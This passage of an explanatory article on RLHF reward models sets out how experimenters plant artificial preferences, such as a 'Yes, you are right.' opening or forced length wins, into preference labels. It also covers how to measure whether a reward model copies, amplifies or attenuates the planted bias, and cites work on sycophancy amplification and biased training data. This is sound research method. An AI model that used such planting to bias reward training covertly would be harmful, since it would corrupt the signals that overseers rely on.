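# Planting and removing biases in preference labels: controlled experiments on where reward model biases come from

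## Why can't the labels alone show where a reward model's bias comes from?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, that estimates how much a person would like the response. Developers train it on comparisons in which a rater (a paid annotator, a user, or sometimes another language model) marks the better of two responses to the same prompt. The reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher reward than the other. Developers then use the reward model in place of the rater to train a chatbot, because asking a person about every response would cost far too much. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

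Reward models often favor surface features like length, bulleted lists or flattery. The original comparisons don't show why, so researchers alter them. They plant an artificial preference or remove a real one, then train a new reward model and compare it with the old one.

Length bias is the best-known example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three public datasets. WebGPT contains about 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to questions. Stack contains pairs of answers from the technical forum StackExchange, with the winner decided by upvotes. RLCD contains pairs of dialogue responses that a language model wrote under two kinds of prompt, one of which asked for something unhelpful, and the response from the better prompt is labeled the winner. The longer response won 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. All three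 reward models tended to score longer responses higher. Across sets of eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between reward and length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

The labels don't show whether longer answers won because they were longer or because they were better. Raters may have liked length, and the reward model may have learned this from them. But the dataset with the mildest lean toward longer answers produced the strongest correlation between length and reward, which would be odd if reward models just copied the lean. This is only a hint, because the datasets differ in many other ways.

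### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

The unit of training data is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label saying which was the chosen one and which the rejected one. The reward model usually starts life as a pretrained language model, its backbone, which developers then adjust until its rewards fit the labels. The formula linking rewards to labels comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking things by paired comparison:

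P(y1 beats y2) = sigmoid(r(y1) − r(y2)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(y1) and r(y2) are the rewards of the two responses. If they are 2.0 and 1.0, the gap is 1 and the formula gives the first response a 73% chance of winning. Training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the rater chose the first response, the pair adds 0.31 to the sum. If the rater chose the second, the pair adds 1.31, and training will push the two rewards closer together or reverse their order.

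The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards for the chosen and rejected responses, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. Rewarding any property that tends to separate chosen from rejected responses will lower the loss, whether or not a rater cared about that property. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) give an example in *RRM* (short for "robust reward model"). If 80% of the chosen responses are longer than the rejected ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models read.

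### Four places where a bias can enter

A reward model's bias can come from the raters' judgments, the sample of responses they saw, the backbone, or the training procedure that turns labels into rewards. More than one of these sources can affect the same reward model.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) plots annotators' quality scores against length and finds that scores rise with length until repetition becomes a problem. It also found that asking annotators to check for particular errors made their overall scores follow those errors more closely, so the instructions affect the scores too. The length plot is still observational, though, and has the same two readings as before.

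Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, got further by comparing a training set with a controlled test. In 2,500 pairs from the data behind several well-known reward models, the response with list-style structure won 65.5% of the time when only one response had it. Jargon won 54.4% of the time. They then used a language model to write minimal pairs, two responses meant to be identical except for one feature, and had people judge 100 of these per feature. With structure isolated, its correlation with people's choices was substantially higher than in the training pairs. With jargon isolated, the correlation was lower. So the lean towards structure looks like something people really want, and the lean towards jargon may have owed more to whatever jargon came packaged with. (The judges were different people from the original raters, and Bharadwaj and colleagues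 note that an isolated feature is easier to notice, so this comparison is suggestive at best.)

The second source is the way features occur together in the responses a rater can choose from. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out that complete answers usually need elaboration, so short, complete answers are rare. A rater who wants completeness and has no opinion on length will therefore keep choosing long answers. It also matters which raters see which responses. In another of their examples, medical experts ask niche questions, get answers full of jargon, and also happen to prefer such answers, so the available responses and the rater's preferences change together.

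A robot experiment shows that the sample of comparisons can bias a reward model even when no human rater is involved. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons of a simulated arm feeding a patient, with labels supplied by a known formula. Nearly all the recorded runs brought the spoon to the mouth from the front, and the reward model learned to reward how far the spoon had moved in that direction instead of how close it was to the mouth. The reward model still predicted 97.6% of held-out labels correctly, but a robot trained on it tended to push the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. That robot succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true formula.

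The third source is the backbone, which can lead to different biases even when the labels are identical. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on the same pairs with the same settings, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. For prompts like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Llama versions ranked words about achievement and freedom relatively higher, while the Gemma versions did so for words about love and family. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but did not close. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and reward models that started from a third backbone, Qwen, still differed from the other two at that size. The experiment tested only single-word answers about values, so it leaves open whether a preference for longer responses is inherited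 in the same way.

The best evidence on the role of fitting again comes from Singhal and colleagues, who tracked the reward model's confidence on each training pair. On most pairs, its confidence stayed low. The pairs it predicted confidently were mostly ones where the longer response had won, and its confident mistakes were overwhelmingly on pairs where the shorter response had won. The model seems to have learned much of what it did from a small set of easy pairs. When they balanced RLCD so that longer responses no longer won more often, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Either fitting or the backbone, which was Llama-7B throughout, could explain why the correlation fell so little.

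### When length and quality move together

A larger dataset cannot always show where the bias comes from, as Liu and colleagues prove. They split whatever influences the label into two quantities: S, how much better one response answers the prompt, and A, how much more it has of some feature unrelated to the prompt, such as length. Their Proposition 3.1 states that ordinary reward model training cannot always distinguish the hypothesis that A affects the label from the hypothesis that it does not. They prove this with one example, in which the chance of a label depends on a weighted sum of S and A, and the two are perfectly correlated, so that A is S rescaled and shifted. Any formula using S alone can then be rewritten as one using both S and A, with exactly the same predictions for every pair.

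Suppose that in every pair, the better response is also longer, by 100 words for each point of quality. If length is measured in hundreds of words, the quality gap and the length gap are always equal. Suppose also that four raters weigh quality and length differently, and that each rater's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the weighted sum of the two gaps.

| Rater | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Chance of choosing the better answer when it is 100 words longer | Same, when it is 100 words shorter |
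|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about quality | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Cares about both | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Cares only about length | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Dislikes length | 3 | −1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

All four choose the better, longer answer 88% of the time, and 73% of the time on the half-point pairs. A million more pairs would make these two estimates more precise but would not help distinguish the rows. The rows differ only in the last column, and by assumption the dataset contains no pairs of that kind.

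Each row of the table can also be read as a reward model. All the rows have the same loss on the training data, so which one training ends at depends on the backbone and the fitting, not the labels. A reward model could therefore favor length even if all its raters were of the first kind, and the labels would look no different.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) states that many reward functions explain the same preference data, whatever the sample size, so a spurious feature can look just like a relevant one.

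### When the correlation is high but imperfect

Perfect correlation is an extreme case, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call it unrealistic in practice. They also show that, in principle, enough data will recover the true reward gaps if three conditions hold: every combination of features has some chance of appearing, those features capture everything that affects the rater's judgment, and no hidden trait of the raters influences both what they see and what they choose. Comparing a short, excellent answer with a long, poor one begins to supply the combinations that the first condition requires.

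When two features are strongly correlated, few pairs have one response ahead on the first feature and behind on the second. For features that follow a bell curve, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the share of such pairs as 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. This share is half with no correlation, about 30% at a correlation of 0.6, about 14% at 0.9, and about 4.5% at 0.99. Those few pairs also tend to be close calls on both features, so their labels are noisy.

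One experiment tested the effect on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. A fixed formula set the labels, weighting truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, and the training sets differed in how strongly the two were correlated. On new pairs with the same correlation as in training, accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3% at zero correlation to 67.6% at 0.9. On pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The correlation across UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so a substantial correlation is realistic. This is a milder case than length against quality, because both features counted towards the labels, but it still shows that a held-out slice of the same dataset is a poor place to look for the problem.

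Length is easy to count, but most preference datasets don't record quality. An analyst who wants to hold quality fixed therefore needs a way to measure it. If longer answers tend to have more of the quality that this measure misses, a preference for that quality will look like a preference for length.

### Changing one thing and retraining

Experimenters can address this by creating the missing pairs or changing the labels on existing ones. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue for collecting pairs of responses that differ in a single factor. To trace a bias to its source, experimenters train one reward model on a preference dataset and another on a copy with one change. They change either the labels on some pairs while keeping every response the same, or one feature of the responses while keeping the labels the same. They train both models from the same backbone with the same settings, then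 test them on minimal pairs. If the models differ by more than a new random seed would produce, the change to the data caused the difference.

Testing on minimal pairs without retraining shows how much a feature raises a reward model's score, but not where that preference came from. Changing one possible source while holding the others fixed can help locate the origin, and this works for sources other than the labels too. Christian and colleagues, for example, held the labels fixed and swapped the backbone. The results of all such comparisons are specific to the setup tested, because the sources can interact. A slight bias in the labels may matter a lot with one backbone and hardly at all with another.

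Natural features are hard to use in these experiments because they can be correlated with quality. If the better answer is nearly always the longer one, flipping labels until longer answers are no longer preferred also removes the preference for better answers. Deleting pairs can cause a similar problem. When Singhal and colleagues balanced WebGPT by length, the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, not much better than chance. An artificial feature avoids this. The experimenter can take a fixed phrase with no bearing on quality, such as the opening "Sure, here is the response:", and add it to one randomly chosen response in each pair, so that it has no systematic link to quality.

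Planting adds a new preference of this kind to the data, at a rate the experimenter sets and therefore knows. Neutralising removes an existing one by deleting, balancing, relabelling or adding pairs until the labels no longer favour the feature.

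## How is an artificial preference planted, and how strong is it?

There are four common ways to plant a preference. An experimenter can attach a marker to responses that raters have already compared, mostly to the winners, or add minimal pairs in which the response with the feature always wins. The experimenter can also overwrite some existing labels with a rule such as "the longer response wins", or discard the raters' labels and generate new ones from a formula with the bias built in. Published descriptions usually give one or two percentages, like "80/20" or "20% of labels", but how strongly the labels favor the feature at a given percentage depends on the method.

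### Measuring strength in log-odds

In the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two rewards equals the log-odds that the first response wins, meaning the logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. The logit function turns a probability into log-odds and undoes the sigmoid:

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

A 50% chance of winning has log-odds of 0, a 70% chance 0.85 and an 88% chance 2. Quality is measured on the same scale, so a response that is better by 2 wins 88% of the time if nothing else matters. The planted strength of a feature is the amount it adds to a response's log-odds of winning when quality stays the same. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that if the reward is a weighted sum of measured features, fitting the Bradley-Terry formula is logistic regression on the differences between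 the two responses' features. The planted strength is the weight this regression should give the planted feature.

In a preference dataset, a feature's prevalence is the share of pairs in which exactly one response has it, and its direction rate is the share of those pairs in which that response won. A pair in which both responses have the feature, or neither does, provides no information about the feature's weight in the reward, because the weight cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly bases its analysis on pairs in which exactly one response agrees with the user. It shows that if the reward model can match the label probabilities exactly, the sign of a single statistic computed from these pairs determines whether the best-fitting reward favors agreement.

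Bharadwaj and colleagues found a direction rate of 65.5% for list-style structure. Its logit, 0.64, would equal the strength of raters' preference for lists only if the two responses in each pair were equally good. An experimenter who plants a marker can calculate the strength of the preference for it exactly.

### Marking responses after the raters have chosen

Suppose an experimenter has 10,000 labeled pairs and wants a prevalence of 40% and a direction rate of 70%. The experimenter draws 4,000 pairs at random and adds "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of the chosen response in 2,800 of them and the rejected response in the other 1,200. The remaining 6,000 pairs and all the labels stay unchanged. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same two percentages for one of its datasets, with "Yes,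 you are right." as the marker.

Bayes' rule gives the strength. Take a pair with responses A and B, and let p be the chance that A won, judging only by the original text. Now suppose we learn that A has the marker and B doesn't. If A won, the chance of this was 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. If A lost, it was 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Bayes' rule multiplies the original odds by the ratio of these two numbers:

odds that A won, given the marker = p / (1 − p) × 0.28 / 0.12 = p / (1 − p) × 7/3

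Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log-odds rise by log(7/3), which equals logit(0.7), or 0.85, for any p. The marked response's chance of having won rises from 12% to 24% if it is worse by 2, from 50% to 70% if the two responses are equally good, and from 88% to 95% if it is better by 2.

The 0.4 appears in both likelihoods and cancels, so prevalence doesn't affect the planted strength. It does affect how precisely training can estimate that strength. If the two responses in every marked pair were equally good, the standard error of the estimate would be about 0.03 with 4,000 marked pairs and about 0.11 with 400.

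This derivation holds only if the choice of which side to mark depends on the label alone. If the experimenter marked the winner 90% of the time in lopsided pairs and 50% in close ones, the strength would be 2.20 in the lopsided pairs and zero in the close ones. The reward model doesn't have to be a good judge of quality, because p can be the best guess from whatever information the model picks up, and the marker still adds 0.85 to its log-odds.

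Winners tend to be better than losers, so a marker that goes mostly to winners ends up mostly on better responses. If the quality gap in every pair is 2, the marked response is the better one in 65% of the marked pairs. Comparing the average reward of marked and unmarked responses in this dataset would therefore measure differences in quality as well as the effect of the marker, a problem that minimal pairs avoid.

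### Two meanings of "80/20"

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a dataset of 1,727 examples in which the chosen response starts with "Yes, you are right." with 80% probability and the rejected response starts with it with 20% probability. This could mean either that exactly one response in every pair starts with the phrase, and that response is the chosen one 80% of the time, or that the experimenters decided at random, separately for each response, whether to include the phrase. For 10,000 pairs, these two methods give quite different expected counts of pairs in which only one response has the phrase.

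| | Exactly one response marked | A separate draw for each response |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen response marked | 8,000 | 6,400 |
| Only the rejected response marked | 2,000 | 400 |
| Both marked | 0 | 1,600 |
| Neither marked | 0 | 1,600 |
| Prevalence | 100% | 68% |
| Direction rate | 80% | 94% |
| Odds in favor of the marker | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| Planted strength | 1.39 | 2.77 |

With separate draws, the chance that only the chosen response gets the marker is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the chance that only the rejected one does is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The strength is logit(0.8) − logit(0.2) ≈ 2.77, exactly double the strength with one marker per pair (about 1.39). A marker of strength 1.39 offsets a quality gap at which the better response would normally win 80% of the time, and one of strength 2.77 offsets a gap at which it would win 94% of the time.

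Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, give the chosen and rejected responses probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which most naturally means separate draws and odds of 16 to 1. The 70% and 30% in Li and colleagues can also be read either way, giving a strength of 0.85 with one marker per pair or 1.69 with separate draws. This difference alone could make a comparison between two such studies wrong by a factor of two. Reporting the four counts in the table would remove the ambiguity.

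### When the marker never loses

Some designs put the marker only on chosen responses. The direction rate is then 100%, and logit(1) is infinite. When both responses in a pair are equally good, the loss on that pair is −log sigmoid(w), where w is the marker's weight. This loss is 0.31 at w = 1, 0.05 at w = 3 and 0.007 at w = 5. It keeps falling as w increases, so no finite weight fits best, a situation statisticians call separation.

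Training still ends with a finite w, but its value depends on the training settings. Under plain gradient descent with a fixed step size, the gradient on w shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−w), so once w is large, doubling the length of training adds only about 0.69 to it. A penalty on large weights gives w a definite best value, but that value depends on the strength of the penalty. Suppose that 10% of pairs have the marker on the winner, that the two responses in each of those pairs are equally good, and that the experimenter adds λw²/2 to the average loss. The best w is then about 3.4 with λ = 0.001 and about 5.2 with λ = 0.0001.

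With one-sided data, the best weight also depends on how common the marker is, unlike in the worked dataset. With λ = 0.001 and the marker in only 1% of pairs, it drops to about 1.6. Training a reward model on one-sided data can show that the model learned the marker, but there is no planted strength to compare with what it learned. Putting the marker on even a few rejected responses provides one.

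### Adding minimal pairs

To plant a preference for bold text, an experimenter can copy a response, put the copy in bold, and add the two versions as a new pair with the bold one marked as chosen. Following an earlier format-bias study, Li and colleagues added pairs like this for bold text (0.7% of the training pairs) and for lists (1.4%).

The added pairs always favor the feature, so on their own they have the separation problem. Bold text avoids it because the original data already include some pairs in which the response with bold loses. Suppose the original data contain 2,000 evenly matched pairs in which exactly one response uses bold, and bold wins half of them. Adding 500 pairs in which bold wins brings the total to 1,500 wins and 1,000 losses, for a strength of log(1.5) = 0.41. If the same 500 pairs instead favored a nonsense word that appears nowhere else, the total would be 500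 wins and no losses, and the strength would be infinite.

Even the 0.41 holds only if the reward model treats all bold text alike. Li and colleagues wrapped whole responses in bold, which people rarely do. A large language model can easily tell a fully bold response from one with a few bold phrases, and can give the fully bold kind a separate weight. Only natural losses by fully bold responses would then limit that weight, and there may be almost none.

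### Overwriting labels with a rule

For features that nearly every pair differs on, such as length, adding a marker makes little sense. The experimenter can instead pick a fraction f of the pairs at random and replace their labels according to a rule, such as always choosing the longer response. If the longer response would have won with probability p under the original labels, it now wins with probability

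(1 − f) × p + f

Dividing the new odds by the old ones and taking the logarithm gives the change in log-odds:

shift = log(1 + f / ((1 − f) × p))

Here p stays in the formula, so the shift depends on quality. With f = 0.2:

| Quality gap (longer minus shorter) | Longer wins, original labels | Longer wins, after overwriting | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 21% | 2.70 |
| −2 | 12% | 30% | 1.13 |
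| 0 | 50% | 60% | 0.41 |
| +2 | 88% | 90% | 0.25 |

A terrible long answer now wins at least 20% of the time because the rule applies regardless of quality, which is a large boost in log-odds. The rule barely helps an excellent long answer, which would probably have won anyway. No single weight for length reproduces this pattern, and the best-fitting weight depends on how many pairs fall in each row. If half the pairs had a gap of −2 and half a gap of +2, the best fit would add 0.69 to the log-odds for being longer and shrink the weight on quality to 0.78 of its original value. If every pair were evenly matched, the best fit would add 0.41 for being longer.

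The reward model also can't match the rule exactly, because it scores one response at a time, while the rule treats a response that is five words longer the same as one that is 500 words longer. For example, among three equally good answers of 100, 200 and 300 words, the overwritten labels favor the 200-word answer over the 100-word one by 0.41, and the 300-word answer over the 200-word one by 0.41. If the rewards match both of these, the 300-word answer must beat the 100-word one by 0.81, but the labels give 0.41 for that comparison too. The trained reward model has to compromise, so a gap between its weight and the labels might come only from this compromise and not from how models learn.

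The phrase "20% of labels" is also ambiguous. Overwriting 2,000 of 10,000 labels in evenly matched pairs changes only about 1,000 of them, because the longer response had already won in the other half. Changing 2,000 labels would require overwriting about 4,000 (f ≈ 0.4), which would increase the shift from 0.41 to 0.85.

Overwriting may resemble how some natural biases arise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe labels as an average over the states a rater may be in, each with its own set of preferences. They suggest that long exposure to stressful or distressing conditions could shift what raters reward. They propose ways to test their idea but report no evidence that it happens. Overwriting with f = 0.2 is the simplest case of such a mixture, equivalent to a rater who judges by quality 80% of the time and by length alone the other 20%.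 If raters do behave this way, the resulting bias would be strongest, in log-odds, where the response it favors is worst.

### Generating all the labels from a formula

The experimenter can also write a reward function, add a bonus for the feature, and use the total to generate all the labels. The experimenter then knows the rater's true preferences, including the preference for quality, which the other methods leave to human judgment.

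In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a simulation like this to test a way of combining a few human labels with many cheap, biased ones. Each response is a list of 20 random numbers, x, and its true reward is the sum of those numbers weighted by 20 true weights, w\*. A simulated human labels 50 pairs by comparing true rewards, with random noise. A biased teacher labels 5,000 pairs using the weights w\* + μv instead, where v is a random direction of length 1 and μ is the size of the bias. Frankel and colleagues raised μ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and averaged over 25 trials, each with new weights and pairs.

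The bias is fairly mild at μ = 1. The 20 true weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution, so w\* has a length of about 4.5. Adding a vector of length 1 usually turns it by about 13 degrees, and the teacher then disagrees with the true ranking on roughly 7% of pairs. The direction v also mixes all 20 features, all of which affect true quality. To plant a preference for a feature irrelevant to quality, the experimenter would instead point v along one whose true weight is zero.

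The teacher always labels the response with the higher biased reward as the winner, with no randomness. The separation problem therefore recurs, now for all the weights at once, because multiplying them all by ten gives the same ranking and a lower loss. The labels determine how large the bias is relative to quality, but not its size in log-odds.

To get a definite strength, the formula has to produce labels with some chance of error. Sun and colleagues used an existing reward model as a simulated rater. It picks the higher-scoring response with probability sigmoid(β × gap), where the gap is the difference between the two scores and β is the rater's reliability. They varied β from 0.5 to 10 with 40,000 comparisons, which gave error rates from 38% down to 5%, and repeated each setup with five random seeds. Most errors fall on pairs with similar scores, which seems realistic. In one experiment,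 Frankel and colleagues instead flipped 5%, 10% or 20% of labels at random, in easy and hard pairs alike. Random flips don't create a preference for any feature, but they weaken any preference that is already there. In evenly matched pairs, flipping 20% of labels would cut a planted direction rate from 70% to 62% and the strength from 0.85 to 0.49.

Sun and colleagues studied error and planted no marker, but adding one to their formula is simple:

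P(marked response wins) = sigmoid(β × (quality gap + bonus))

The strength of a planted preference is β times the bonus, so readers can't work it out from a paper that reports only the bonus. For example, a bonus of 0.85 makes the favored response win 60% of the time against an equally good one if β is 0.5, and 93% of the time if β is 3.

The direction rate also has to be interpreted differently here. Suppose β is 1, the bonus is 0.85, and the experimenter adds markers at random before the rater chooses. Suppose also that the marked response is better by 2 in half the pairs and worse by 2 in the other half. It wins 95% of the first group and 24% of the second, for a direction rate of 59%. The logit of 59% is 0.37, less than half the true strength. A direction rate of 70% would require a bonus of about 1.7. In the dataset with markers added after labeling, the same rate meant a strength of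 0.85, about half as much, because the markers there had gone mostly to better responses.

### Controls

For the comparison, the experimenter needs to know both the planted strength and how the marker would have affected the reward model's scores without any planting. The table shows a reasonable set of training runs for a marker added after labeling, with at most one marked response per pair.

| Training data | Prevalence | Direction rate | Planted strength |
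|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanted | 0% | none | none |
| Random marker | 40% | 50% | 0 |
| Planted liking | 40% | 70% | 0.85 |
| Stronger planted liking | 40% | 90% | 2.20 |
| Planted dislike | 40% | 30% | −0.85 |
| Rarer planted liking | 10% | 70% | 0.85 |

Training a reward model without the planted preference makes it possible to detect preferences that come from the backbone or the original labels. For example, the model might already give higher scores to responses that begin with "Yes, you are right." because that phrase resembles other friendly openings that raters preferred. Yang and colleagues include such a run and report how each model's accuracy differs from that of the same model trained on unaltered data.

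The random-marker run exposes the reward model to the marker as often as the planted run does, but its labels give no reason to favor it. If the backbone already has a preference for the marker, 4,000 pairs in which the marker wins half the time should push that preference towards zero, whereas the unplanted run would leave it unchanged. Subtracting the unplanted result from the planted one would then mix the effect of the planted preference with the effect of seeing the marker at all. The datasets in Li and colleagues with a 50% direction rate can serve as this control. When the preference is planted by adding minimal pairs, the equivalent control adds the same number of pairs and picks the winners by coin flip. When it is planted by overwriting labels, the control replaces the same fraction with coin flips, which separates the effect of the rule from the damage of losing real labels.

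Random seeds affect both the training and the data. If the experimenter draws each marker's side at random with a 70% chance of the winner, a dataset with 4,000 marked pairs will have a direction rate within about 1.5 percentage points of 70% in most draws. With 40 marked pairs, the rate could easily be from 55% to 85%, so the planted strength would vary from run to run. Fixing the exact number of marked winners and losers removes this variation. Results can still depend on which pairs are marked, the order of the training data, and the starting values of the part of the model that outputs the reward, so an experiment should vary all three with new seeds across runs. Yang and colleagues used three runs, which is enough to notice large instability but gives only a rough estimate of the spread.

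Several direction rates are necessary because a single one can mislead. If a reward model learns a weight of 0.85 at a 70% direction rate, it might be tracking the labels closely, or this backbone might learn that weight from any moderately helpful marker. Running 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% would distinguish these explanations. Prevalence should vary separately from the direction rate, since changing prevalence leaves the planted strength unchanged. Li and colleagues crossed prevalences of 20%, 40% and 80% with direction rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the learned weight in such a grid rises with prevalence while the direction rate stays at 70%, the rise comes from the training rather than from a stronger preference in the labels.

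## How can copying be told from amplification and attenuation?

An experimenter can tell copying from amplification and attenuation by comparing the weight a reward model gives the marker with the weight an ideal learner would fit to the same labels. The ideal learner has unlimited pairs of the same kind and finds the reward with the lowest average loss. In the dataset with a 70% direction rate, its weight equals the planted strength, 0.85, if the marker was added after labeling. With quality held fixed, a reward model that adds 0.85 to the reward of a response that opens with the marker is copying the bias, one that adds 1.2 is amplifying it, and one that adds 0.5 is attenuating it.

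*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses a yardstick of this kind for classifiers. It defines a model's bias as the model's reliance on a shortcut feature minus an optimal classifier's reliance on that feature. The subtraction matters because even an optimal classifier uses a shortcut when it carries real information about the label.

A reward model that faithfully copies its training labels can still be a bad one. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) points out that measures of amplification only compare a model with its training data, which may already be biased. A model that learns exactly 0.85 for "Sure, here is the response:" still rewards a worthless phrase.

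The ideal weight can also depend on which pairs the dataset contains. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if no Bradley-Terry reward reproduces the preferences exactly, the best-fitting one changes with the distribution of responses. With overwritten labels, for example, the best weight for being longer was 0.69 with lopsided pairs and 0.41 with even ones. The experimenter should therefore calculate the ideal weight for the actual training pairs.

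### Win rates and the ranking trap

The most common measurement is the win rate on minimal pairs, the share of pairs in which the response with the feature gets the higher reward. It can't be compared directly with the direction rate in the labels, because it depends only on which response gets more reward, not on how much more. A reward model that copies a 70% preference perfectly gives the response with the feature 0.85 more reward in every otherwise equal pair, so its win rate is 100%.

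| | Mean reward gap | Predicted probability | Win rate | Correlation of marker with winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | n/a | n/a | 70% | 0.40 |
| Attenuating model | 0.20 | 55% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Faithful copy | 0.85 | 70% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Amplifying model | 2.20 | 90% | 100% | 1.00 |

Even the attenuating model beats the label rate by 30 points, so a win rate above the label rate is no proof of amplification.

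The same thing happens in other fields. In *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024) studied a commercial voter file that assigns each person the race with the highest predicted probability. In North Carolina, the file undercounted African-American voters by 28.2 percentage points. Poorly calibrated probabilities accounted for 16.3 of these points, and picking the most likely race accounted for the other 11.9. Dong and colleagues prove that picking the most likely race causes errors even when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, unless the model can identify everyone's race with certainty. Drawing each label at random from the predicted probabilities would avoid this bias, as *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) also notes. Studies of amplification in image classifiers, such as *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* by Hall,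 van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), often compare top predictions with label rates, so some of the amplification they report may come from picking the top prediction. Hermann and colleagues avoid this mismatch by comparing yes-or-no decisions from the trained model with those from the optimal one.

List-style structure shows how misleading the comparison can be. Its direction rate in the training labels was 65.5%, but the models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred it in 89.5% of minimal pairs. That looks like strong amplification. But when people judged minimal pairs of the same kind, they picked the structured version about as often as the reward models did. (Each human verdict was a majority of three, which exaggerates a preference too. If each judge independently picked the list 70% of the time, the majority would pick it 78% of the time.)

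Real win rates usually fall short of 100% because the gap varies from pair to pair, so a high win rate may reflect a consistent gap rather than a large one. If gaps follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the win rate is 98%. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, it is 63%, although the average gap is five times as large.

In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), reward models trained on data biased toward responses that mention "AI" preferred the "AI" version in 62.6% to 96.8% of pairs with similar content, compared with 12.9% to 30.3% for reward models trained elsewhere. This is decent evidence that the training data changed the direction of the preference. The paper also describes the model at 96.8%, which uses a method called WARM, as the most biased of the robust models, but the win rate alone doesn't show this. WARM averages the weights of several reward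 models, which might make the score gap between the two versions more consistent without making it larger.

### Reward gaps, probabilities and correlations

The mean reward gap is the average difference in reward between the two versions of a response. It is in log-odds, like the planted strength, so the experimenter can compare the two directly. But a mean gap of 0.85 could come from a gap of 0.85 on every prompt, or from a gap of 3.4 on a quarter of prompts and zero on the rest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* adds that the mean gap determines how light optimization changes a policy, while the effect of strong optimization depends more on the highest-scoring responses.

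Putting each gap through the sigmoid gives a predicted probability, which is easier to interpret. But averaging these probabilities generally gives a different result from converting the average gap. If half the gaps are 0 and half are 1.7, the mean probability is 67%, while the mean gap of 0.85 converts to 70%. It's safer to average the gaps first and convert the result.

Both measurements assume that the model's probabilities are calibrated. A model is calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives one response a 70% chance of winning, that response wins 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found that reward models' calibration tracks their benchmark accuracy strongly but not perfectly, so a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee good calibration. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends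 checking calibration on held-out pairs instead of treating the raw reward as an absolute measure.

Poor calibration can look like amplification. If a reward model is overconfident about everything, with every gap twice as large as it should be, its gap for the marker will be 1.70, but its weight on quality will also be doubled. To detect this, the experimenter can take held-out pairs without the marker and find the single reward multiplier that minimizes the loss on them. Here it would be about 0.5, which brings the marker's gap back to 0.85. Both gaps are worth reporting. The raw gap is too large by the definition above, but the marker's weight relative to quality hasn't changed, and best-of-N selection would pick the same responses with or without the rescaling.

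Correlation is the hardest measurement to interpret. On minimal pairs in random order, a 70% preference in the labels gives a correlation of 0.40 between having the marker and winning. A reward model that copies this preference faithfully ranks the marked response higher in every pair, which gives a correlation of 1, so faithful copying can look like amplification. Bharadwaj and colleagues compare such label and model correlations for five real biases.

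Correlating the feature with the rewards avoids ranking, but the result depends on the test set. Suppose a reward model adds 0.85 to the reward when a response has a marker, and half of the test responses, chosen at random, have it. With the same reward model, the correlation between marker and reward is 0.39 if quality has a standard deviation of 1, and 0.14 if quality has a standard deviation of 3.

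### The label-rate trap

Using probabilities instead of rankings isn't enough when raters themselves like the feature, because the direction rate then understates how much they like it, as it does with the formula-generated labels. If raters add a bonus of 1 for the feature and the quality gap is +2 or −2 equally often, the response with the feature wins 95% of the time when the gap is +2 and 27% of the time when it is −2, for a direction rate of 61%.

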